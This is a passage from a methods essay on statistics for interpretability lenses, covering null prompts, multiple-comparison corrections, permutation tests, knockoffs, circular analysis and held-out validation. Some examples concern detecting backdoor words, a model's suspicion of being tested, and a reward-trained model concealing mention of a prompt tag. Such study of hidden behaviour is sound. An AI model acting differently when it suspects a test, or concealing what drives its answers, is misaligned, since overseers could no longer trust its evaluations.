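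The null prompt should also match the test prompt in topic. A staged safety scenario and a request for a recipe differ in topic, length, tone and much else. A much better null is a scenario with the same subject and characters but without the clue that it is staged.

A run of matching readouts is weaker evidence when the layers are similar. Suppose a word has a 1% chance of being in the top ten at any given layer, and it appears there in eight layers in a row. The probability of this is 0.01^8, or one in ten quadrillion, if the layers are independent, but closer to 1% if they contain nearly the same vector. A null that randomises each layer separately produces the first figure, which makes almost any persistent word look highly significant. Applying the same rotation to all layers, or shuffling the labels of whole prompts, preserves the similarity between layers.

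The fine-tuning study found this kind of repetition. Within single layers, the Jacobian lens usually ranked the backdoor's words higher than the logit lens did. When the researchers combined the ranks over all layers, the Jacobian lens rarely did better than the logit lens, because it raised the ranks of the same unrelated words in many layers.

A null can also preserve the effect it is meant to remove. If the matched prompt for the spider example used the phrase "the eight-legged animal", it would avoid the word "webs", but the model would still represent a spider. "Spider" would rank just as high in both prompts, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the original readout meant nothing. Using "tarantula" as a control word would cause the same problem. Before relying on a null, a researcher needs a reason, independent of the lens, to believe that the effect is absent from it.

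## Correcting for the number of readouts searched

The dead salmon in the title of Méloux and colleagues' paper comes from a real fMRI study, *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009). The researchers showed the 3.8-pound fish photographs of people in social situations, for ten seconds at a time with twelve seconds of rest in between, and asked it to judge what each person was feeling. They compared the signal during the photographs with the signal during rest in each of 8,064 voxels.

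Sixteen voxels, in groups of at least three, differed with a p-value below 0.001, and several of them formed a cluster inside the fish's brain cavity. With 8,064 tests at that cutoff, we would expect about eight false positives by chance. Sixteen is not very surprising either, because the researchers had smoothed the images, as is usual, and smoothing correlates the errors of neighbouring voxels. When they corrected for the number of voxels, no voxel remained significant, even at a permitted error rate of 25%.

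A cutoff of 0.001 doesn't adjust for the number of tests a researcher runs, so a full scan of 130,000 voxels would produce about 130 false positives. In a longer article with the same title, Bennett, Baird and colleagues point out that their field applied the same cutoffs to searches of 15,000 voxels and of 45,000. In 2008, 193 of 260 fMRI studies in the journal *NeuroImage* corrected for multiple comparisons, but at one conference poster session only 9 of 42 researchers did.

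### Chance hits in a grid of readouts

A lens produces a search of similar size. Take a prompt of 200 tokens, 25 layers and a vocabulary of 100,000 words, and suppose that the lens ranks the vocabulary at random in each of the 5,000 cells. A given word then has a probability of 10/100,000, or 0.0001, of being in the top ten of any one cell. The probability that it reaches the top ten somewhere in the grid is

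$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{5000} \approx 0.39.$$

Researchers often search for many related words at once. In this random grid, a list of 50 words about deception would produce about 50 words × 5,000 readouts × 0.0001 = 25 hits, and the chance of no hits would be about one in 70 billion. If a hit requires the word to rank first, a single word still has a 5% chance of at least one hit, and the list should produce two or three.

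Unlike in random rankings, words like "test" appear in real readouts far more often than words like "marmot". A grid of this size always has 50,000 places in its top-ten lists, so the average word gets half a place per prompt whatever the lens does. But a word that reaches the top ten in 0.1% of ordinary hidden states should appear five times per prompt. The figure of 0.39 therefore illustrates the scale of the problem but is not a baseline for any particular word.

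The cells are not independent either. In the extreme case where all 25 layers give the same ranking at each position, the grid contains only 200 different lists, and the chance that a given word appears anywhere falls from 39% to 2%. When the word does appear, it fills a column of 25 cells. It still appears in an average of 0.5 cells per prompt, but the chance hits are rarer and look much more convincing. Hits for related words clump in the same way, so a word list might get no hits on one prompt and 200 on the next.

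### Two error rates

*Rejecting* a null hypothesis means declaring that an effect exists. Suppose a researcher tests $m$ null hypotheses and rejects $R$ of them, of which $V$ are false positives. The *familywise error rate* is the probability that $V$ is at least one. The *false discovery rate* is the average of $V/R$, counting the ratio as zero when $R = 0$.

*Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) introduced this rate because a single error doesn't always ruin a conclusion. If someone screens 10,000 transcripts and passes 200 to a human reader, ten false leads among them are tolerable. The familywise rate suits a claim that "fake" appeared in one transcript and that the model therefore suspected a test, because a single error would make that claim wrong.

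When no effect exists anywhere, every discovery is false, so $V/R$ is 1 whenever the researcher rejects anything, and the false discovery rate equals the familywise error rate. Otherwise the false discovery rate is equal or lower, so a method that controls only that rate can detect more effects.

### Eight layers, worked through

Suppose a researcher tests whether "seven" ranks higher in prompts that involve a calculation with that answer than in matched prompts that don't. She runs the test at eight layers of a small model, at one position, and computes each p-value from 999 shuffles of the prompt labels. The table lists invented results from the smallest p-value to the largest, with the cutoffs for three corrections at a level of 0.05. The last column is for the maximum test, which is described later.

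| Layer | p-value | Bonferroni cutoff | Holm cutoff | Benjamini–Hochberg cutoff | Corrected p-value, maximum test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.001 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 | 0.003 |
| 8 | 0.003 | 0.0063 | 0.0071 | 0.0125 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 0.007 | 0.0063 | 0.0083 | 0.0188 | 0.017 |
| 9 | 0.014 | 0.0063 | 0.0100 | 0.0250 | 0.035 |
| 5 | 0.033 | 0.0063 | 0.0125 | 0.0313 | 0.081 |
| 10 | 0.036 | 0.0063 | 0.0167 | 0.0375 | 0.088 |
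| 4 | 0.048 | 0.0063 | 0.0250 | 0.0438 | 0.116 |
| 3 | 0.640 | 0.0063 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 | 0.922 |

Without any correction, seven layers pass at 0.05.

The **Bonferroni** correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of 0.05/8 = 0.00625. Layers 7 and 8 pass. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. So if each of the eight tests has at most a 0.00625 chance of a false positive, the chance of any false positive is at most 0.05, however the tests depend on each other.

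**Holm's method** gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never rejects fewer hypotheses. The method, introduced in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure* (Holm, 1979), compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/8, the next with 0.05/7, the next with 0.05/6, and so on, and stops at the first failure. Layer 6 now passes because 0.007 is below 0.0083. Layer 9 fails because 0.014 is above 0.01, so the procedure stops with three significant layers.

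The cutoff can grow without raising the chance of a false rejection above 5%. Suppose five of the eight null hypotheses are true. By Bonferroni's argument, there is at least a 95% chance that all five of their p-values are above 0.05/5. When the procedure reaches the first of these five, it has rejected at most the three false hypotheses, so at least five remain and the cutoff is no higher than 0.05/5. If all five p-values are above 0.05/5, the procedure therefore stops before rejecting a true hypothesis. Holm concludes that his method should replace Bonferroni's wherever researchers use Bonferroni's for tests. In his example of ten tests with four very strong effects and two moderate ones, the chance of detecting both moderate effects is 0.439 with Bonferroni's method and 0.565 with his.

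**The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure** controls the false discovery rate. It starts from the largest p-value and works down, comparing the $i$-th smallest with $0.05\,i/m$, until one passes. It then rejects that hypothesis and all those with smaller p-values. In the table, layers 3 and 4 fail and layer 10 is the first to pass, with a p-value of 0.036 against a cutoff of 0.0375, so the procedure rejects the hypotheses for six layers. These include layer 5, even though its p-value is above its own cutoff.

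If a researcher rejects every null hypothesis with a p-value up to 0.036, the expected number of false positives is at most 8 × 0.036 = 0.288, even if all eight null hypotheses are true. Six layers meet that cutoff, so the ratio of this bound to the number of rejections is 0.288/6 = 0.048, which is within the permitted 5%. The procedure uses the loosest cutoff that keeps this ratio within the limit.

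Benjamini and Hochberg proved their guarantee for independent tests, but tests on neighbouring layers are far from independent. Later work extended the guarantee to certain kinds of positive dependence. A version valid under any dependence divides every cutoff by $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/m$, which is about 2.7 for eight tests and 9.1 for 5,000. In the example, it would keep only layers 7 and 8, no more than Bonferroni keeps.

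The false discovery rate also depends on which tests a researcher puts in the same family. Suppose the researcher adds 92 tests that are certain to succeed, such as whether the word the model is about to write ranks high in the last layer. All 92 have tiny p-values, so the eight original layers now rank 93rd to 100th, where the cutoffs run from 0.0465 to 0.05. Layer 4 now passes too, so seven of the eight layers pass. With the 92 added tests, that makes 99 discoveries. If an average of 5% are false, that is about five, and all of them could be among the seven layers. Lens studies can easily have this problem because the last few layers nearly always show the next token, so those layers belong in a separate family.

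### The largest value in the grid

Bonferroni and Holm protect against the worst possible dependence between tests, so they are stricter than necessary for grids of similar cells. If 25 layers formed five independent groups of five identical layers, there would be only five distinct tests. The right cutoff would be about 0.01, but Bonferroni would set it at 0.002. In real grids, the groups have no clear boundaries and nobody knows them in advance.

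The permutation test on the maximum solves this by measuring the dependence instead of assuming it. A familywise error happens exactly when the largest value among the true nulls exceeds the cutoff, *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement* notes, so a researcher only needs to know how large that maximum tends to be by chance. The procedure has four steps:

1. For every cell, calculate a statistic that compares the two groups of prompts, such as a t-statistic for the difference in the word's rank.
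2. Shuffle the labels of the prompts, recalculate the whole grid and write down only its largest value.
3. Repeat this 999 times.
4. For each cell of the real grid, add one to the number of shuffled maxima that equal or exceed its value, and divide by 1,000. The result is that cell's corrected p-value.

The last column of the table gives plausible results for eight layers that are similar enough to behave like two or three independent tests. Four layers pass, one more than under Holm's method, with the same control of the familywise error rate.

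If $V$ independent statistics each stay below $t$ with probability $F(t)$, the largest exceeds $t$ with probability $1 - F(t)^V$. Brainder's *Why the maximum statistic?* (2017) derives this and adds that permutation gives the distribution of the maximum without assuming independence. Each shuffled grid comes from the same hidden states as the real one, so if neighbouring layers give similar values in the real grid, they also do in the shuffled ones. The more similar these values are, the fewer separate chances a shuffled grid has to produce a large one, and the lower the cutoff.

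The correction also works when some cells contain real effects. False positives can then occur only in the remaining cells, and the largest value among those cannot exceed the largest value in the entire grid.

*Controlling the familywise error rate in widefield optical neuroimaging of functional connectivity* tested the method on real data by repeatedly dividing normal mice into two arbitrary groups and comparing images of their brain activity, so every positive had to be false. Permutation always kept the familywise error rate under control. Gaussian random field theory, which calculates the cutoff from a formula for smooth random images, was supposed to allow a 5% rate but reached 62% when applied to single pixels. A variant based on the t-distribution could achieve 5% but was sensitive to its assumptions. Using such formulas on lens grids would require assumptions about hidden states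 that nobody has checked, which is a good reason to use permutation instead.

### What to shuffle, and what to compare

*Nonparametric permutation tests for functional neuroimaging* (2002) brought this approach to ordinary brain-imaging researchers with worked examples and free software. Applying it to a lens is mostly straightforward. The researcher runs each prompt through the model once, stores the ranks, and then only shuffles the labels, so a thousand shuffles take little compute.

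As with the null models described earlier, each shuffled label must apply to all of a prompt's cells and words. Sometimes the unit that must stay together is larger than a prompt. Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues (2014), in *Permutation inference for the general linear model*, use *exchangeability blocks*, which are sets of observations that a shuffle must either keep together or rearrange only internally. If a researcher writes 200 matched pairs of prompts from six templates, and pairs from the same template tend to give similar results, the labels of all pairs from one template should be swapped together. This leaves only 2⁶, or 64, possible arrangements, so the p-value can't fall below about 0.016, and the 200 pairs provide much less evidence than 200 independent pairs would.

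The statistic must also be comparable between cells. If the scores in one layer vary ten times as much as those in the others, that layer will supply nearly every shuffled maximum, and real effects elsewhere will have little chance of being detected. Winkler and colleagues therefore recommend statistics such as t, which divide a difference by its variability, and warn against raw regression coefficients. In the salmon scan, voxels with a stronger average signal also fluctuated more over time, with a correlation of 0.54. Raw lens scores can likewise vary more in some layers, or for some words, than in others.

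Unlike layers, token positions do not correspond across prompts, so the fortieth token of one prompt has nothing to do with the fortieth token of another. Brain-imaging researchers handle a similar problem by warping each person's brain onto a standard template, so that a voxel refers to the same location in everyone, but prompts have no such template. A researcher can instead compare positions with the same role, such as the last token before the answer, or first reduce each prompt to one number per layer, such as the word's best rank at any position. With the second option, both groups need prompts of similar length, because a longer prompt has more chances to produce a good rank.

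The maximum has to cover everything the researcher searched. Someone who checked 50 words in 5,000 cells should take the largest of 250,000 values in each shuffle. Someone who read through the top-ten lists and would have reported any interesting word has searched the entire vocabulary, or 500 million combinations. The calculation is still possible, but the cutoff may be so high that only very strong effects pass it.

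### The cost of a strict cutoff

Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Go Figure*, warn that strict cutoffs can make brain images misleading. In one of their examples, a corrected map of a standard attention task showed a single active region, on the right side of the brain, so a reader would have concluded that the activity was confined to that side. A second map, which also showed results below the cutoff in fainter colours, revealed that the same region on the left also responded, but less strongly.

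The same mistake is easy to make with a lens grid. In the table, Holm's method finds "seven" only in layers 6 to 8. The p-value of 0.014 in layer 9 gives no support to the claim that the model computes the answer in layers 6 to 8 and discards it by layer 9. Taylor and colleagues recommend outlining the results that pass and fading the others gradually, which would work just as well in a heat map of ranks.

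### First place at any layer and position

In their *directed-modulation* experiment, where models thought about one thing while copying another, Gurnee and colleagues used a scoring rule that looks prone to false positives. The models had to think of a member of a category in some trials and the result of an arithmetic expression in others. A trial of either kind counted as positive if the target word ranked first in the Jacobian lens readout at any layer and any position.

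Reading a sentence of about ten tokens at 25 layers gives the target word about 250 chances per trial to rank first. If 100,000 words were ranked at random each time, this would happen at least once in about 0.25% of trials, but the rate for a real word could be far higher.

The researchers measured that rate rather than calculating it, by applying the same rule to the baseline trials, which had no instruction about what to think. The rule is a form of maximum statistic, because whether a word comes first anywhere depends only on its best rank in the whole grid. The share of positive baseline trials directly estimates how often the search finds the target by chance, including the effects of word frequency and of similar neighbouring cells. That share was approximately zero, so the number of cells can't explain the substantial share of positive trials when the models followed the instruction.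 The number of cells also doesn't explain why the share of positive instructed trials tended to rise with model size, since the researchers sampled 25 layers regardless of a model's depth.

A baseline rate of "approximately zero" is more informative when it comes from more trials. If none of 100 baseline trials is positive, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. With 1,000 trials, the limit is 0.3%.

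The baseline also does not rule out other explanations, such as the priming discussed earlier for the category trials. The arithmetic trials largely avoid priming, because "3² − 2" does not contain the word "seven", but an arithmetic instruction might fill the readouts with numbers in general. A rule that accepts a match in any cell would then count many chance matches as successes. Suppose a number comes first in 40 cells, and each time it is one of ten digits chosen at random. The correct answer would come first at least once in 98.5% of trials, even if the model had calculated nothing. The baseline would stay near zero, because few numbers would appear without the instruction.

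This concern is realistic. In a third task, the models silently counted the characters in a line of text, and the readouts for a 40-character line contained "forty" but also 39, 41, 43, "fifty" and "thirty". For that task the researchers used a stricter measure. They calculated the share of correct numbers among only the readouts with a number in first place, so wrong numbers lowered the score.

Researchers could run a similar check on the arithmetic trials with almost no extra work, by scoring each trial for the answers to the other trials' expressions under the same any-cell rule. If "seven" comes first about as often when the answer is four as when it is seven, the readouts reflect arithmetic in general. If it comes first mostly when the answer is seven, the model has very probably worked out the result. Repeatedly shuffling the answers among the trials would turn this comparison into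 a permutation test.

The any-cell rule also supports only a claim about the grid as a whole, because a positive trial means that the target ranked first in at least one cell. The more striking observation, that "nine" appears in earlier layers than "seven", requires a test of layer order.

### Knockoffs and sparse autoencoder features

Researchers have applied false discovery control to sparse autoencoders, whose features pose a similar search problem. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) used a method called *knockoffs* to look for features related to the sentiment of film reviews. Enkhbayar used 4,096 labelled sentences and kept the 512 most active of the 32,768 features in the autoencoder for one layer of Pythia-70M, a very small language model.

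A knockoff is a synthetic copy of a feature. It has the same correlations with the other features as the original does, but it contains no information about the labels beyond what the original features already provide. Enkhbayar generated one for each feature and trained a classifier to predict sentiment from all 1,024 originals and copies together. Each feature $j$ then receives a score

$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|,$$

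where $\beta_j$ is the weight the classifier gives to the original and $\tilde\beta_j$ the weight it gives to the copy.

If a feature adds nothing to the prediction, the original and the copy are interchangeable, and $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of large negative scores therefore estimates how many of the large positive ones are due to luck. The method chooses the smallest cutoff $t$ for which

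$$\frac{1 + \#\{W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{W_j \ge t\}} \le q,$$

where $q$ is the permitted false discovery rate. With $q = 0.1$, the cutoff was 0.158 and 129 features passed. The formula implies that no more than 11 features had scores of −0.158 or below.

Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the features carry information about sentiment and the rest do not. The claim about the rest doesn't follow, because a feature can miss the cutoff when its signal is weak or when another feature carries the same information. He also writes that at most 10% of the 129 selected features are false positives, but the method controls only the average proportion of false positives over many repetitions, and the proportion in a particular selection can be higher.

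A more serious doubt is whether the copies follow the same joint distribution as the originals, as the guarantee requires. Enkhbayar drew them from a normal distribution, but autoencoder features are designed to be zero most of the time. One of the ten strongest findings was active on only 5.2% of the sentences, and a normally distributed copy would not reproduce that pattern. The real false discovery rate could therefore differ from 10%. The study used one random set of copies and reported the classifier's accuracy, 77.4%, only on its training data.

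A version for lenses would replace features with words, and ask which words in the readouts distinguish, for example, prompts where a model suspects a test from prompts where it does not. It could not use the entire vocabulary, because a vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has coordinates, so some of the scores determine all the others before normalisation. In the largest GPT-2, a suitable set of 1,600 scores determines the rest. A copy must preserve a word's relation to every other word. If the other words determine its score exactly, the only copy that does this is the score itself, so the original can never distinguish the prompts better than its copy.

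The researcher would therefore have to choose a few hundred words in advance, or test groups of related words. Groups would also help with synonyms, because knockoffs test whether a word adds information beyond all the others. Tested separately, "fake" and "fraud" might both fail because each makes the other redundant. Enkhbayar suggests handling the autoencoder's size by testing groups first and then the features within them, and the same plan would suit a vocabulary.

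The number of labelled prompts would have to be well above the number of words or groups, and 25 layers of one prompt would not count as 25 prompts. Lens scores are probably closer to a normal distribution than autoencoder features are, which would make the copies more realistic, but this needs checking, for example by running the whole procedure many times with randomly assigned labels. Any word it selects in these runs is a false discovery, so at $q = 0.1$ it should select nothing in at least 90% of them.

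## Choosing after looking, and validation on held-out data

A correction for multiple comparisons limits how often a search produces false findings. It does not make the estimated size of a finding accurate, and it covers only the options that the researcher remembers to count. Fresh data can solve both problems if nobody has used them to make a choice.

### The best of 25 useless layers

Suppose a researcher wants to use lens readouts to detect whether a model suspects it is being tested. She has 40 labelled prompts, and the model is suspicious on half of them. At each of 25 layers, she turns the readout into a yes-or-no guess for each prompt and counts the correct guesses. Suppose also that the readouts are unrelated to suspicion, so every layer's true accuracy is 50%, and that the layers are independent.

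With 40 prompts, a layer's score has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 40}$, or 7.9 percentage points. A layer she picked in advance would have a 4% chance of getting at least 26 prompts right, but the best of the 25 layers gets about 26 right on average, or 65%. If she then tries that layer on 40 new prompts, she should expect 20 right, or 50%, because its high score on the first 40 was due to chance.

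With 400 prompts, the best layer would score only about 55%. Trying more options raises the best score. If she also tried four token positions and three word lists, she would have 300 combinations. If these were all independent, the best would score about 72% with 40 prompts. Real layers resemble each other, which reduces the inflation. If the 25 layers behaved like five independent ones, the best would score about 59%.

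### Double dipping in brain imaging

*Circular analysis* means using the same data to choose what to measure and then to measure it. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, call this "double dipping" and argue that it distorts the reported numbers and invalidates the tests unless the result is independent of the selection criterion. For example, a researcher could pick the layer whose readouts contain the most complete words on ordinary text. That choice doesn't use the labels, so the accuracy at that layer would still be an unbiased estimate. Kriegeskorte and colleagues reviewed 134 fMRI papers published in five leading journals in 2008 and found at least one circular analysis in 42% of them.

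A second paper from the same year began with numbers that looked too good. Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, pointed out that noise in two measures limits the correlation one can expect between them:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{\text{reliability}_A \times \text{reliability}_B}.$$

Reliability is how consistent a measure's results are when someone repeats it. The reliability of personality scales rarely exceeds 0.8 and that of brain scans rarely exceeds 0.7, so even if a personality trait and brain activity were perfectly related, their measured correlation should be only about 0.75. Yet one study reported a correlation of 0.96 between people's proneness to anxiety and the activity of one brain region.

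Vul and colleagues collected 55 articles with 274 significant correlations of this kind and asked the researchers how they had calculated them. Of the 53 teams that replied, 28 had picked voxels whose activity correlated with the personality measure, then reported the correlation in those voxels from the same scans.

Circular selection can also bias comparisons that played no part in the choice. In a simulation from MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, a region responded equally to conditions A and B. When the region's outline came from the difference between A and D in the same data, A and B appeared to differ (p < 0.01), but they did not when the outline came from independent data. Picking voxels with a strong response to A favours those where noise raised A, and B does not share that noise. A lens study would repeat this mistake if it chose the layer where "fake" ranks highest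 in staged scenarios compared with recipes, then used the same staged prompts to compare staged scenarios with real ones.

*Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (2009), the main reply to Vul and colleagues, rejects the charge that researchers used a two-step procedure. It argues that testing the whole brain identifies the regions with reliable correlations in a single valid step, and that the survey asked only how researchers plotted their data afterwards. Nichols and Poline (2009), in *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies"*, also thought the criticism was overstated and said its valid points were already familiar to the field.

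A properly corrected test of 25 layers is a valid test of whether an effect exists, even when the same prompts are used to pick the layer with the largest effect. However, the estimated size of the effect at that layer is still too high on average.

### A stricter cutoff inflates the estimate

Correcting for multiple comparisons can make the overestimate worse. Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the published correlations were grossly inflated but mainly blamed the combination of small samples and strict corrections. With 16 participants, a correlation must be at least 0.74 to have a p-value below 0.001, so a study that uses this cutoff will report no smaller correlation, however weak the true one is. With 100 participants, the minimum is 0.32.

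The same thing happens with layers. Suppose one layer really detects suspicion, with a true accuracy of 65%, and the researcher tests it on 40 prompts.

| Cutoff for the p-value | Correct guesses needed | Chance that the layer passes | Average score when it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05, uncorrected | 26 of 40 | 57% | 70% |
| 0.002, Bonferroni for 25 layers | 30 of 40 | 12% | 77% |

The correction protects her from false positives at the other 24 layers, but it raises the overestimate at this layer from 5 points to 12. On new prompts, the layer would score about 65% with or without the correction. She therefore needs both a corrected p-value from the search and an accuracy measured on prompts that played no part in it.

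### What a lens study chooses

The layer is the most obvious choice in a lens study, but researchers also choose the token positions, the prompts, the lens itself, the words to look for and $k$, the number of top-ranked tokens that count as a hit. Published studies differ widely on $k$. Gurnee and colleagues required a word to rank first in their directed-modulation experiment, while Ni and Zou accepted the top 100. The word list matters too, as the two lens scores for evaluation awareness showed earlier.

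Five bands of layers, four positions, three values of $k$, four word lists and two lenses make 480 possible analyses. The researcher also chooses which examples to print. Showing the most striking column from 200 prompts is the same kind of selection as reporting the best of 200 layers, and a reader who sees only that column cannot tell how the other 199 looked.

This problem can arise even if nobody runs all 480 analyses. A researcher who looks at the readouts and then runs one analysis that seems natural might have run a different one if the readouts had been different. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* describes how researchers do this without any intent to deceive, alternating for months between preliminary graphs and preliminary tests until they lose track of which came first. A clickable grid of readouts makes it easy to work the same way.

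In *Variability in the Analysis of a Single Neuroimaging Dataset by Many Teams*, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) measured how much such choices matter in brain imaging. They gave 70 teams the same scans of 108 people making decisions about gambles, and nine hypotheses to test. No two teams analysed the data in the same way. For one hypothesis, 84% of the teams reported a significant result, and for three others only about 6% did. For the remaining five, between 21% and 37% did, so the result depended heavily on which team did the analysis.

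These teams could not switch to a more promising question because their hypotheses were set in advance, so the experiment shows the effect of the analysis alone. Many teams that reached opposite conclusions had similar brain maps before they applied their cutoffs. A lens researcher can run a version of this experiment alone, since the hidden states need computing only once. Reporting the result for every reasonable combination of layers, $k$ and word list would show whether the conclusion depends on a particular combination.

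### The best cell among the dots

In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) studied whether language models calculate while they process meaningless filler, such as a row of dots between a question and its answer. One question was "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?" They applied the logit lens at the filler positions and looked for the two atomic numbers, 74 and 6, and their sum.

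They also fitted a Jacobian lens to DeepSeek V3, a large open model, to check whether the logit lens was missing anything. They compared the lenses on the 244 addition problems, out of 1,000, that the model got right. For each of the two addends and the sum, they searched every layer and position for the cell where the top-ranked integer was correct most often, and reported the rate in that cell on the same 244 examples. With the logit lens, the rates were 78.7% for the first addend, 57.8% for the second and 88.5% for the sum. The best cells were the same with the Jacobian lens, and the rates differed by at most two percentage points.

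Choosing the best cell this way inflates scores, but the effect here is small. A rate of 57.8% on 244 examples has a standard error of about three points, so the best of several similar cells may look a few points better than it is. When the researchers scored the decoded tokens against a different example's numbers, the match rate was only about 1%, so luck cannot explain the rates. The comparison between the lenses is also still fair, because the best cell for each was chosen from the same grid.

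The location of the best cell is less certain. When Brauer and colleagues repeated the analysis on a version of the model with higher numerical precision, the best position for the second number moved by four positions in a run of only ten filler dots. A claim that the model holds that number at one particular dot would need support from new examples.

The figure for the sum has a different problem. Its best cell was at the answer position, one layer before the output, and the examples were those where the model was about to write the correct sum. The sum was almost guaranteed to appear in that cell for these examples, and to be absent from it when the model was about to write a wrong answer. The readouts from the filler positions are more informative. The sum was among the top two numbers there in 21.7% of the correct examples and 2.0% of the incorrect ones, and the way the researchers sorted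 the examples did not force that difference.

The researchers also chose a cutoff after seeing the results. In a test with 50 dots, they marked the positions where the first number ranked top in more than 15% of examples at some layer. Copying the model's stored state at those 12 positions from one prompt into another raised the first prompt's answer by 65 ranks in the second, while copying the other 41 positions raised it by 12. The researchers disclosed that they had also tried cutoffs of 20% and 30%, which gave weaker localisation. Choosing among three cutoffs can exaggerate a result slightly, but it could hardly produce a gap this large.

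### A word list taken from the model's reasoning

A word list can favour one outcome even when every later step is sound. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, trained Qwen3-8B to treat any statement inside a special tag in its prompt as true, including statements absent from its training. A model could learn to act as if the statements were true without believing them, so they used a Jacobian lens to look for signs of disbelief. They counted how many of the lens's top ten tokens were words such as "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", and averaged the count over layers 16 to 28.

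At the end of the tag, the original model's readouts contained an average of 0.534 such words for a false statement and 0.007 for a true one. For the trained model, the averages were 0.013 and 0.010. Sutradhar and Roger take this to suggest that the trained model does not internally treat the statement as false.

The list had 15 English and 35 Chinese words, and the Chinese ones came from the model's own reasoning. The paper does not state which prompts produced that reasoning. If the original model produced it in response to the same false statements, the list consists largely of words that this model uses to express disbelief. The original model would then score high partly because the list was built from its own output, and a trained model that expressed disbelief in other words would score near zero.

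Some of the paper's other comparisons reduce this worry. The trained models scored 0.31 to 0.34 on false statements placed in the prompt without the tag, compared with 0.01 or less inside the tag, so the list can detect something like disbelief in these models. However, the original model scored 1.74 on the same statements, so training may have either made the model less sceptical in general or changed the relevant vocabulary. Fitting a new lens to each trained model gave the same results, so a mismatched lens is unlikely, but the list may still be mismatched.

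A fairer list would take words from both models' reasoning about one set of false statements. The researchers would then fix the list and score only other statements. The choice of layers is less of a concern, because they plot the count for each layer, so readers can see what count a different band of layers would give.

Training can also create circularity. One version of the model was rewarded for acting on the tagged statement without mentioning the tag, which is nearly the behaviour that the study measures. Sutradhar and Roger warn that this makes the measure harder to trust, even though they tested the model on different kinds of question. The lens readouts provided a check outside the reward. When a user challenged this version, it more often abandoned statements whose readouts contained more falsity words (rank correlation −0.37). Before the reward training, the correlation was 0.03,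 so the readout predicted the behaviour in only one of the two models.

### Four sets of text

A researcher can avoid most of these problems by deciding in advance what each piece of text is for.

| Set | Use | Fixed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Lens-fitting text | Estimating the lens | The lens |
| Discovery prompts | Browsing readouts and collecting ideas and words | The hypothesis and a few candidate word lists |
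| Selection prompts | Comparing layers, positions, $k$ and word lists | One complete rule |
| Test prompts | Applying that rule once | The reported result |

The researcher can examine the discovery prompts as often as she likes but can use the test prompts only once. If she sees a disappointing result, adds two words to the list and runs the test again, she has used the test prompts for selection and needs new ones. Overlap between the lens-fitting text and the other sets does less harm, because fitting a lens doesn't use the labels, but it is easy to avoid by fitting the lens on generic text.

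*Leakage* occurs when information about the test prompts reaches the earlier steps, usually because the test prompts closely resemble prompts used in those steps. Suppose a researcher has 50 questions, each in four paraphrases, and randomly assigns 80% of the 200 prompts to selection and 20% to testing. For each test prompt, the chance that at least one of the other three paraphrases is in the selection set is $1 - 0.2^3$, or about 99%. If all the paraphrases of a question share a label, a detector can score well on the test by recognising the question.

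Shared entities cause the same problem. If most of the staged scenarios involve an executive called Kyle, a detector may learn the name. Shared templates are harder to notice. In the evaluation-awareness study, the misleading AUC of 0.975 came from the prompts' first two words. A random split would have appeared to confirm that score, because the held-out prompts begin with the same words.

The remedy is to split the data by group, so that all prompts sharing a question, an entity or a template end up in the same set. The right group depends on the claim. Holding out whole questions is enough to show that a detector works on new questions, but showing that it works on new kinds of scenario requires holding out whole templates.

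### When prompts are scarce

Setting aside a quarter of 40 prompts leaves only ten for the test, too few for a firm conclusion. *Cross-validation* uses every prompt for testing once. The researcher divides the 40 prompts into five *folds* of eight, fits her detector on four folds, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until she has tested on every fold. But if she does this for every layer and reports the best average, she has the same problem as picking the best of 25 useless layers, because she used all 40 prompts to choose the layer.

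*Nested cross-validation* repeats the choice in each round without using the test prompts. She sets eight prompts aside and runs a second cross-validation on the other 32 to choose the layer, the word list and $k$. Then she tests the winning combination on the eight. After five rounds, each of the 40 prompts has been tested once, and if the layers are useless, the expected score is 50%.

The five rounds may choose five different layers, so the final score measures how well her whole procedure works, including how it chooses a layer. It is not evidence for a claim about layer 14 in particular. If the choice keeps changing from round to round, she has good reason not to make such a claim.

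### Writing the plan down first

A data split works only if the researcher keeps to it, and readers usually cannot tell whether she did. In a *preregistration*, she publishes a dated plan before she runs the test. For a lens study, the plan would specify the model, the lens, the layers, the positions, $k$, the words, the statistic, and which result would count as failure.

*Is political ideology correlated with brain structure?* shows the benefit. The researchers searched the brain scans of half their participants and found a negative relationship between social ideology and the volume of the anterior cingulate cortex. They preregistered this finding before analysing the other half, but it did not appear there or in the combined data.

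Preregistration is easier to cheat in lens studies than in scanner studies, because collecting new scans takes months, while a researcher can run a lens in seconds, see the result and then register a plan that predicts it. A plan is more convincing if the test prompts are written after it is registered, or if somebody else writes them and withholds them until the plan is public.

### Anchor words frozen before the test

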